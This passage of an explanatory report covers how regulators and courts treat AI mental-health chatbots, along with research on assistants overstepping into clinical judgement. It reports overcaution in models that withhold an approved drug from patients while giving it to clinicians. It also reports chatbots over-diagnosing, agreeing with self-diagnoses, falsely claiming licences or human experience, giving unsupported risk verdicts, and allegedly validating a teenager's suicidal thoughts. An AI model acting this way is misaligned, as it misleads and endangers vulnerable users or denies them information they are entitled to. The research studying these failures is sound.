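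The committee doubted the value of comparing the device with a waiting list, a common design in which the control group receives nothing during the trial. Members wanted trials to measure both how well patients function and their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and to count the safety events that the device missed. They wanted the label to state clearly that users are talking to an AI, and to include crisis information and warnings about overuse.

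The FDA then asked about three expansions. In the first, people with a diagnosis could buy the device over the counter. In the second, it would diagnose and treat depression by itself. In the third, it would do this for several conditions in anyone who had been feeling sad. The committee considered all three significantly riskier than the prescription version. It would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression, with the diagnosis reliably verified and evidence as strong as for supervised use. An accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, assessing severity and detecting suicidality, which the committee judged current AI unable to do reliably. Members also feared that the third version would leave underserved groups with bots while other people got human care.

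The committee was even more cautious about paediatric use. According to the FDA Law Blog's *The AI Chatbot Is In* (2025), members were so concerned that they did not know what to say. But the minutes do record some specific requests, including large paediatric trials, strict limits on use and continuous clinician oversight.

Speakers disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth team developed Therabot, warned against rules tied to a single diagnosis or to prescriptions, partly because people already use unregulated language models widely. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials for any AI therapy tool, and no autonomous tools for minors until those tools had proved safe and effective in adults.

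Members repeatedly asked for precise definitions that separate therapy from wellness, but the minutes contain none. When Dr Torous, a member, asked how Slingshot AI kept its product on the wellness side, Hull cited repeated disclosures that the tool cannot diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. Tom Maddox, another participant, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may have to limit what these systems do. His argument tends to support the functional approach, which the FDA has not adopted for wellness products.

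### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It changes no policy, and the FDA expressly left open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. Patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

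The paper's main proposal is a framework that rates each function of a device on two axes. One axis is what the function does, and the other is how serious the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the activity axis:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart problem;
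- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action by the device under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The first two matter most for an assistant that only talks, and the FDA recognises that the boundary between them may be gradual. According to Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

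Assistants are also harder to classify because their replies can change over a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. An assistant might explain common causes of poor sleep in its first reply and, ten messages later, tell the user which treatment to ask for. A regulator who examined only the first reply would misjudge how directive the product is.

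The framework is less helpful on hand-over, the step of directing a user to a crisis service or clinician. A firm recommendation to seek emergency care is action-directing, so an assistant moves towards the riskier end of the activity axis when it does what safety requires. The FDA recognises that too little urgency can delay care, and that too much can cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment and, over time, make people trust the warnings less. But rating hand-over as a riskier function could discourage makers from building it, unless the agency also makes clear that leaving it out is worse.

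The FDA is considering a form of testing modelled on how clinicians qualify, because nobody can test every possible conversation. A maker would first test the finished product's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. This would not always require a prospective clinical trial. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Abrams had objected to this at the 2025 meeting, arguing that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly.

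Many device makers build on another company's model, which that company may update. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, and asks how makers should detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three large gaps in the FDA's framework. The FDA does not say which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the framework fits the existing device classes. The first gap matters most for non-diagnostic assistants, because the framework applies only to devices. Answers may take years. For AI devices more generally, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and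 an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later.

### No authorised product, and a limited pilot

The FDA had authorised no generative AI devices for any purpose by September 2026, according to a health department spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive, though it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use other kinds of AI. The agency does clear software for psychiatric conditions. In October 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone product for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Patients use it alongside clinician-managed outpatient care.

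Some generative products can nevertheless reach patients through a pilot. The rules are in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. The FDA may agree not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while a company collects data on real patients. The exemption has narrow limits:

- The product must be a device for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and it must not present a potential for serious risk.
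- For mental health, it must aim to improve outcomes in depression or anxiety.
- The exemption covers only care within ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme that rewards results.
- The FDA expects the company to apply for marketing authorisation eventually, using the data it has collected.

Two of the first four participants work in mental health. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that SonderMind would offer a smartphone app for use alongside therapy or medication, but not to people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Limbic's Unpacked delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute sessions for which a clinician remains responsible. Clinicians review the content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

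A consumer wellbeing app can benefit from this pilot only if its maker accepts that it is a device and brings in clinicians. Many companies prefer to avoid FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarifies what it wants. General chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

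### What the states require

States license therapists, and several have used that power to restrict AI. Others have written consumer-protection rules that apply to chatbots whether or not they offer anything like therapy.

#### Reserving therapy for licensed professionals

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054). It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state may impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

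The act's definition of therapy covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could include almost any wellbeing app, since people use such apps for that purpose. The act exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A library of breathing exercises clearly fits this exception. It is less clear whether a conversation composed for one user does, and the act does not define "materials". Another exception, for peer support, would not cover an assistant, because it applies to individuals with lived experience of a mental-health condition or recovery from substance use.

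Illinois places tighter limits on licensed professionals. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with clients. Under the act, therapeutic communication includes offering emotional support or empathy to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. An Illinois counsellor therefore apparently may not give clients a chatbot to comfort them between sessions, although those clients can use ChatGPT for comfort on their own.

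Rhode Island followed in June 2026 with S 2197, the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). Much of its wording matches the Illinois act, but legislators made several changes that matter for assistants.

| | Illinois | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of therapy | Services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Services to diagnose or treat mental health |
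| Therapeutic conversation between AI and a professional's client | Forbidden | Allowed within an established relationship, with consent and oversight |
| Tools cleared by the FDA | No exemption | Exempt |
| Approved research | No exemption | Exempt |
| Penalty for offering unlicensed therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | The act sets no specific fine, but a state office may investigate |

Rhode Island's law omits the word "improve", which leaves much more room for ordinary wellbeing support. Its exemption for FDA-cleared tools does not help generative products until the agency clears one, and taking part in the TEMPO pilot is not clearance. A service such as Limbic's would instead have to rely on the clinician's relationship with the patient. Even that might not be enough in Illinois, where the act forbids licensed professionals to let AI have any therapeutic communication with clients.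 Vermont also passed a law in 2026 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

#### Restricting claims, or permitting chatbots with duties

Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, bars providers from representing that an AI system can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care, and from programming it to do work that would count as such care if a person did it. Self-help products remain lawful if they do not purport to provide professional care. Tennessee's SB 1580, from 2026, targets companies that present an AI system as a qualified mental-health professional.

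A rule about claims is comparatively easy to enforce, because an investigator can read an advertisement or ask a chatbot whether it has a licence. Such a rule would cover the Character.AI character that claimed a counsellor's licence, but not an assistant that describes itself correctly and then tells a user that she has panic disorder. Nevada's rule about function can cover that assistant, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as professional care in a conversation.

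Utah permits mental-health chatbots but imposes duties on their suppliers. HB 452, passed in 2025, applies to generative chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The law also restricts advertising within conversations and bars suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. A supplier that files and follows a detailed safety policy gains a defence against certain charges of unlicensed practice.

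Utah's most useful contribution to drawing the line is its reasonable-person test, which a company cannot escape with a disclaimer if the rest of the product gives the opposite impression. The law also gives companies a reason to write down how they test a chatbot and involve licensed clinicians, whereas a ban encourages them to avoid the subject.

#### Crisis protocols

California's SB 243 and New York's companion-chatbot law regulate chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, even if the operator makes no health claim. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California also requires operators to publish their protocol and allows people injured by a violation to sue. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law.

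Rhode Island enacted similar duties in S 2195, alongside its therapy law. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) describes a protocol that also covers users who say they want to harm others. When a chatbot detects an expression the protocol covers, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also tell users that it is not human at the start of a session and at least every three hours during a long one. Developers must report to the attorney general each year how often their protocols activated.

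These reports could provide useful information about a problem that companies mostly monitor in private. However, a low number of activations could mean either that few users were in danger or that the system failed to recognise them, and the duty to refer depends on detection.

#### One assistant under several laws

A developer might advertise an assistant as a way to feel less stressed. The assistant listens, suggests optional exercises and remembers earlier conversations. Its legal position would vary considerably, even if it never gave a clinical opinion.

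| Law | Likely position of the assistant |
|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | Not a device if it is low risk, because the claim concerns stress and no disease |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | Uncertain, because reducing stress might count as improving mental health |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | Probably outside the therapy rules while it neither diagnoses nor treats |
| Nevada AB 406 | Probably lawful as self-help if it neither claims nor performs professional care |
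| Utah HB 452 | Covered if a reasonable person would expect help with a mental-health condition |
| California and New York companion laws | Covered if it can sustain the kind of relationship they describe |

A single advertisement promising relief from depression would change several of these answers. A change to the model that made it start naming conditions could also do so, but the maker might not notice that its legal position had changed.

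### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental-health technology in 2025. The regulator asks makers to define their product's intended purpose, including who will use it and for what, and then considers whether that purpose is medical. It also considers how complex the software is. A program that displays fixed information may fall outside device law even if that information is about depression, but one that processes a user's answers to guide treatment is much more likely to be a device.

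A language-model assistant is hard to classify under this approach because it is complex by nature, so its status depends heavily on whether its purpose counts as medical. Easing the symptoms of an anxiety disorder is a medical purpose, but supporting someone through ordinary stress may not be, and the same exercises can serve both. Slingshot AI responded to this uncertainty by withdrawing Ash. Limbic instead obtained UK certification for a mental-health AI product as a Class IIa device, a medium-risk category, and was the first company to do so, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its UK product, Limbic Care, offers conversational support and guided cognitive behavioural exercises.

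The EU also relies on intended purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation defines this by the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a device under the regulation. A company that advertises its product as relieving depression therefore cannot rely on terms of use that call the product entertainment. The regulation generally places device software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

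The EU's AI Act still applies to an assistant that remains a wellbeing product. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The act also bans certain manipulative systems, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. These rules do not require evidence that the assistant helps its users.

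### Lawsuits and liability

Families who blame chatbots for a death have mostly sued under general law on defective products and negligence. A maker can face such a claim even if its product satisfies the FDA's wellness policy.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, has done the most to clarify the law. A mother alleged that Character.AI's chatbots contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Because courts assume a plaintiff's factual allegations are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case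 and several others, which left the allegations untested at trial.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say OpenAI rushed the model's release. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response, arguing that their son had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California that month, alleging further suicides and severe delusions. A court would have to decide what happened and whether the product's design caused it.

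If OpenAI's figure is correct, it raises the question of whether repeated referrals are enough when the rest of the conversation makes matters worse. The crisis-protocol laws do not answer that question, and a company could comply with a duty to refer and still have designed a dangerous product.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a clinician recommends or supervises the assistant. Dr Clarkson asked at the FDA's 2025 meeting whether developers, clinicians or patients would then be accountable. Jacobson thought developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily said that in practice the organisations deploying a tool usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. Abrams warned that FDA authorisation might leave injured users worse off, because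 a company could use it to defend itself against their claims.

Illinois and Rhode Island assign responsibility for AI outputs differently. In Illinois, a professional who uses AI for the permitted tasks is fully responsible for all its outputs. A Rhode Island professional is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight of the patient's use, but not for the algorithms or outputs that the vendor controls. The Rhode Island rule is fairer to a clinician who cannot inspect the model, but a patient harmed by a bad output may have to seek a remedy from the vendor.

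## How do assistants overstep into clinical judgement?

An assistant can overstep in four main ways: naming a condition, recommending or changing a treatment, claiming credentials or human experience, or judging risk without enough evidence from the conversation. Each of these replies fails at least one of the three tests, which cover conclusions, clinical actions and professional reliance.

| Kind of overreach | Example | Test it fails |
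|---|---|---|
| Naming a condition | "What you're describing is ADHD." | Conclusion |
| Recommending or changing treatment | "Halve your dose for a week and see how you feel." | Action |
| Claiming credentials or human experience | "I've counselled many people through this." | Reliance |
| Unsupported verdict on risk | "You're not a danger to yourself." | Conclusion |

An assistant oversteps into clinical judgement when it frames normal emotional reactions as clinical disorders, which *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) calls overpathologizing. The paper also distinguishes harm that an assistant starts from harm that it goes along with. For example, an assistant starts the harm by suggesting bipolar disorder to someone who mentioned a busy week, and goes along with it by agreeing with a user who already believes they have the disorder.

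### Why it happens

Assistants probably overstep partly because reinforcement learning favours replies that score well. To someone comparing two replies, "this sounds like depression" often looks more helpful than "I can't tell from what you've said". In mathematics or programming, a developer can check a confident answer and withhold the reward if it is wrong. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIRAMIND* that questions about mental health rarely have an answer anyone can check. Training can therefore reward a direct answer without testing whether the evidence justified it.

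Users also ask assistants for clinical judgements. Xiao and colleagues describe people who tell a story and want to know what it means, or whether a feeling is a sign of danger. Some users already assume in their questions that something is wrong. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma (2026) gave four models 106 teaching cases from a psychiatric casebook, including one person who had no disorder. All four models named a disorder for that person. But the instructions had said that every patient had at least one diagnosis, much as a user who asks "Which disorder do I have?" assumes there is one.

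Personas also make assistants more likely to overstep. An operator can write system instructions that make the assistant act as a warm counsellor, and users of platforms such as Character.AI can create their own characters. The model then produces text that suits the role. Therapists in novels, films and transcripts often tell clients what they think is wrong, so a model playing a therapist is likely to do the same.

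The wording of a reply gives the user little idea of how strong the evidence is. A model can write "this is consistent with generalised anxiety" as fluently after two sentences from the user as after a full history. A detailed, careful-looking assessment can also mislead. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested 880 ways of getting open models to rate depression from interviews. A model's ratings of separate symptoms usually agreed closely with one another, but across the 880 set-ups, how closely they agreed had almost no relation to accuracy.

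These causes can reinforce one another over several messages. For example, a user may wonder about ADHD, the assistant replies that the symptoms fit, the user's next message treats the label as settled, and the assistant builds on it. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) warns that people's own interpretations can then seem confirmed by an outside source, partly because models tend to agree with users.

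### How accurately models name disorders

Models often do well on written cases. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a scoping review, reports generally good results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and similar models, and some of these models matched or outperformed mental-health professionals. However, a model can find most of the true diagnoses and still add many false ones.

*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) found this with GPT-4o on cases from the same book. Only 40.4% of the model's diagnoses were correct, rising to 65.3% when it had to follow decision trees adapted from a diagnostic handbook. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compares models with professionals on first-person accounts by people with personality disorders. The models found nearly every case of borderline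 personality disorder but also diagnosed it in people who did not have it. The professionals missed a third of the cases but made no false diagnoses of the disorder.

| Who diagnosed | Material | True diagnoses found | Diagnoses given that were correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Casebook | 76.7% | 40.4% | Sarma and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with decision trees | Casebook | 70.9% | 65.3% | Sarma and colleagues |
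| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Casebook | 77% | 53% | Sarma |
| GPT-4.1 | Casebook | 75% | 57% | Sarma |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Casebook | 79% | 63% | Sarma |
| o3-pro | Casebook | 82% | 76% | Sarma |
| Several models | Borderline personality disorder | 97.9% | 72.7% | *Patterns vs. Patients* |
| Professionals | Borderline personality disorder | 66.7% | 100% | *Patterns vs. Patients* |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the better results for o3-pro suggest that newer models may add fewer false labels. A simple check also reduced false labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 257 diagnoses for the 106 cases, 133 of them wrong. Sarma showed the model pairs of its own diagnoses and asked whether both were necessary. This removed 54 of the wrong diagnoses but also removed three correct ones. Much of the over-labelling therefore came from how the model produced its first answer, and removing it required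 no new medical knowledge.

#### Ordinary distress

Casebooks cannot show how often models mistake ordinary distress for illness, because nearly everyone in them is ill. Lin's interviews are more informative. The 189 participants had also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire closely related to the PHQ-9. Lin looked at the 540 set-ups that ranked people by severity reasonably well. On average, 35% of these set-ups flagged each participant who reported few or no symptoms.

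Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Two of these set-ups picked at random disagreed on 40% of participants. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, but in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had scored above the questionnaire's threshold, Qwen would flag 24 as depressed and Mistral would flag 80. Reversing the answer letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically moved the share flagged by 21 percentage points. Calibrating the models on 40 people whose scores were known raised accuracy from about 60% to 75%, but the maker of a general chatbot usually has no such scores for its users.

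*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes how models rating posts about wellbeing read too much into some and too little into others. One model's explanation treated "existential crisis" as evidence of profound, lasting distress, although people often use such words loosely. Another counted only named feelings such as anxiety or sadness, and left out frustration and anger because they were not on its list.

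Models also miss illness in people who seem to be coping. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, interviews with 555 people about recent stressful experiences. The interviewers had not asked about psychiatric symptoms, but each participant had separately completed a structured diagnostic interview. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, its explanation often listed the symptoms and then mentioned that the person was functioning well or had support. The researchers caution that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

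### Why accuracy on written cases does not carry over

Accuracy can overstate how well a model performs, even when it is tested on real interviews. The best result in Zhu and colleagues' study was GPT-4.1 Mini's 86% accuracy for depression. But only 14.6% of participants had depression, so a program that answered "no" every time would have been right about 85% of the time. For anxiety disorders, the best model's 72% accuracy was slightly below what such a program would have achieved. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, no result exceeded 0.38.

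Written cases are easier to assess than conversations because someone has already chosen the relevant facts. Sarma notes that teaching cases contain more complete information than clinicians usually have. A casebook entry on bipolar disorder will mention that the patient slept little and spent recklessly for two weeks, two years ago. A user who feels low now may not think to mention such an episode, especially if it felt good at the time. Without that detail, the same story looks like depression.

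An assistant would have to ask for such facts. *MTDiag* (2026), which introduces a set of diagnostic conversations for testing models, describes a medical history as something doctor and patient negotiate. Patients forget, misunderstand questions, express themselves vaguely and sometimes resist a diagnosis. So a model may be poor at obtaining a good history even if it can interpret one.

The clearest tests of assistants' clinical judgement come from general medicine. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations with simulated patients and tested 15 models on both versions. Accuracy fell sharply in the consultations and stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. Resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate and needed fewer turns. The models often stopped asking questions too early and missed findings that would have distinguished between conditions. Their accuracy also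 varied with the patient's education and language fluency, which would matter for a public chatbot.

*Hx2Dx* (2026) reports similar results for more recent models. Seven models questioned a simulated patient in each of 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The best, GLM 5.3 Flash, reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases. These cases were difficult and mostly outside psychiatry, so the percentage is weak evidence of how well models diagnose depression. But psychiatric diagnosis depends even more on what patients report, because there is usually no scan or blood test to correct a poor history.

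Few studies have tested language models on psychiatric diagnosis under realistic conditions. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a meta-analysis, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Fourteen used existing records, 13 used written cases or other simulations, and only two followed patients prospectively.

### Faulty reasoning behind acceptable answers

An assistant can give good advice but justify it with claims about the user that nothing in the conversation supports. For example, it might sensibly suggest seeing a doctor about poor sleep, but give as the reason that the user is "suppressing unresolved grief". This explanation is a clinical interpretation, and the user may remember it longer than the advice.

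*MIRAMIND* is a set of tests for this reasoning as well as the final answer. Xiao and colleagues combined 13 datasets covering six kinds of task, such as identifying distorted thoughts, detecting conditions from social-media posts, choosing counselling strategies and answering psychiatry questions. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They call it a *restraint failure* when a model draws a conclusion stronger than its evidence, such as when it turns general distress into a specific diagnosis or an ambiguous situation into a confident recommendation.

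Models that knew psychiatry did not always show good judgement about a person. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75 on psychiatry questions but only 0.20 on choosing counselling strategies for a short case summary, and o4-mini scored 0.74 and 0.21. Some of that difference may come from the answer key, since several strategies can suit the same client, and from the tests' different scoring methods.

Xiao and colleagues also had a language model divide each written explanation into steps and look for irrelevant, redundant or contradictory ones. Two models could reach the same correct label in different ways, one by linking it to the person's words and the other by following a generic template. DeepSeek-R1's explanations were highly informative but averaged nearly eight steps and had a contradiction rate of 4.1%. The researchers then trained a small model, Mindora, on difficult cases and on explanations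 rewritten to connect evidence with conclusions. Mindora had the best average rank across the tests and a contradiction rate of 1.5%, which suggests that training can reduce contradictions.

The evidence for a general restraint gap is less direct than the term implies. The researchers scored explanations from only a 5% sample, and none of their measures directly tests whether a conclusion is too strong for the evidence. They infer the gap mainly from uneven results across tasks and from individual examples. The examples are still useful to developers because a test that scored only the final answers would have passed them.

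### What models recommend to different people

The most extensive evidence about treatment advice comes from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of whether models give different advice to a clinician, a family member and the person affected. The title refers to a curbside consultation, in which one doctor informally asks another for an opinion.

The researchers wrote 19 short cases. Seventeen described conditions such as depression, bulimia and a first episode of schizophrenia. The other two, everyday stress and grief three weeks after a spouse's death, were controls in which treatment was probably unnecessary. Each case had three versions with the same clinical content. The clinician's version read like a medical note, the caregiver's was in plain English, and the patient's had the misspellings and missing apostrophes of a quickly typed message.

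Each version ended with one of five questions. One was open, such as "What would you recommend for me?" The other four asked whether the model would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures such as brain stimulation, or apps. The researchers put every combination three times to each of 41 models from eight developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna then extracted the treatments and resources named in the 35,055 replies. It agreed with human coders on whether a reply advised against something about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In a separate task, 29 of the models rated long lists of possible treatments for each case, from -3 for harmful to +3 for excellent.

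#### How the answers changed

Models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. A disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to advise, appeared in 14% of replies to caregivers and patients and 6% of replies to clinicians. The rate for this disclaimer was below 2% for 21 of the models but 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

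The suggested treatments also varied with who was asking. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models suggested the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in about 85% of the relevant replies to clinicians, usually as an addition to a first drug that had only partly worked. Only 13% to 19% of replies to caregivers and patients mentioned them. Replies to clinicians were also much more likely to include a dose.

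The largest contrast concerned lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only medicine that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder.

| Replies that included lisdexamfetamine | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question about what to do | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Question about medication | 91% | 83% | 79% |

Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended the drug in all three replies to a clinician's open question and in none of their three replies to a patient's. Models that never volunteered the drug to patients still gave it an average rating of +2.2 for patients, so they did not seem to rate it as a bad choice for them.

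The models' recommendations depended on the question as well as the person asking. Only 8 of the 239 options that models commonly recommended on the open question had an average rating below zero, compared with 136 of 777 on the questions about a particular type of treatment. For everyday stress, models suggested the meditation app Headspace in 6.5% of replies to the open question and 84% of replies to the question about apps. Asking about a treatment made models much more likely to offer one, even though "no" was always a possible answer.

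In reply to the open question, models named far fewer interventions for the two controls (an average of 1.6 for stress and 5.0 for grief) than across all cases (11.8). When they rated treatments for stress, they put "no intervention" first or tied for first 93% of the time. For grief, they suggested supportive psychotherapy in 54% of replies and rated it above having no therapy. This is some of the best evidence that recent models don't routinely treat ordinary distress as illness, at least when a short message makes clear that it is ordinary.

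#### How far the audit shows overreach

The audit does not measure how many replies overreached. The researchers did not define correct answers because experts disagree about many treatments. They counted a treatment as recommended whenever a reply mentioned it without discouraging its use. "Doctors sometimes prescribe lisdexamfetamine for this" therefore counts the same as "you should take lisdexamfetamine", though only the second tells the reader to take the drug.

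The audit also does not fully show why answers changed. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases of illness, but the patient's version named it in only seven. Their writing styles differed too, so a model may have responded to the stated diagnosis or the medical vocabulary rather than the person's role. However, the missing diagnosis cannot fully explain the difference with lisdexamfetamine, because answers usually mentioned the drug when patients asked about medication.

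The researchers also sent single messages to the models without the system instructions, memory and safety classifiers of a finished product. Few of the cases included any previous treatment, so the audit provides little evidence about the more dangerous situation in which someone already taking a drug asks whether to stop. One expert interviewed by JMIR Publications worried that general chatbots may contradict the professional treating the user.

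### False credentials and claims of experience

A false claim to be a therapist makes every other kind of overreach more persuasive. The Character.AI character that claimed a counsellor's licence and experience since 1999 is one example. DHInsights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) describes another on the same platform, called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which had recorded nearly 46 million interactions by November 2025. Such characters can therefore reach a very large audience, although the figure counts interactions rather than people. Several US states now prohibit presenting an AI system as a licensed professional.

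In both cases the false claim was part of the character. An ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to play a therapist would probably claim a licence much less often, but these cases don't show how often. The practical danger is that users can create thousands of therapist characters even on a platform that has published a general safety policy.

Claims of human experience are harder to judge. OrthoAtlanta's *AI Therapist?* summarises a study in which three licensed psychologists reviewed AI counselling replies and criticised, among other things, "deceptive empathy", such as the phrase "I understand". People use that phrase so casually that few users would take it as a claim of human experience. "I went through a divorce too" is much worse, because it is a false statement of fact that gives the user a reason to trust the advice that follows.

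### Verdicts on risk

When an assistant tells someone that they are safe or at high risk, it may be drawing the conclusion it can least support. *Evaluation of large language models on mental health* reports a 2025 test in which 15 models judged from Chinese translations of social-media posts whether the writer had suicidal thoughts. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate at 69.5%, and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Newer models may do better, but even perfect recognition of suicidal thoughts in a post would not show how likely the writer was to act on them. NICE advises trained clinicians against using risk scales to predict this. Wrongly telling someone that they are at low risk also does more harm than declining to judge their risk.

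### The cost of too much caution

A developer could prevent most overreach by making an assistant refuse to discuss conditions or treatments. Critics point out that many people have nobody else to ask. More than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals, according to US health agency figures cited by DHInsights. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* notes that many countries have fewer than five psychiatrists per 100,000 people.

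The lisdexamfetamine results are good evidence that cautious assistants can withhold useful information. The assistants mentioned the approved drug unprompted far more often to clinicians, who could easily look it up, than to patients. The audit did not follow real patients, so it cannot show that anyone missed treatment as a result. Because the drug requires a prescription, hearing about it would mainly give someone without a clinician a reason to find one.

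Flathers and colleagues think a complete ban on recommendations is probably not the best policy, partly because people can find the same information through a web search. Giving full answers only to clinicians would require either reliable proof of who is asking or a guess based on writing style. Guessing could disadvantage people who write informally, and anyone could get around it by copying a clinician's style. They prefer giving everyone cautious general information and frequently auditing what models recommend.

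A serious counterargument is that a model could mistake bulimia for binge-eating disorder and point someone towards a dangerous drug. Binge eating also occurs in other eating disorders, and the audited models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. The audit did not test whether models can distinguish between these conditions based on a patient's own description.

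Giving general information can avoid most of this danger. An assistant could explain that a medicine exists for binge-eating disorder, that it can be harmful in some similar conditions, and that a doctor would need to determine which condition a person has. This doesn't draw conclusions about the user or direct their treatment. Models already come fairly close to this when they mention the drug to patients and caregivers. Of 265 such replies, 191 referred to a prescriber and only four gave a dose.

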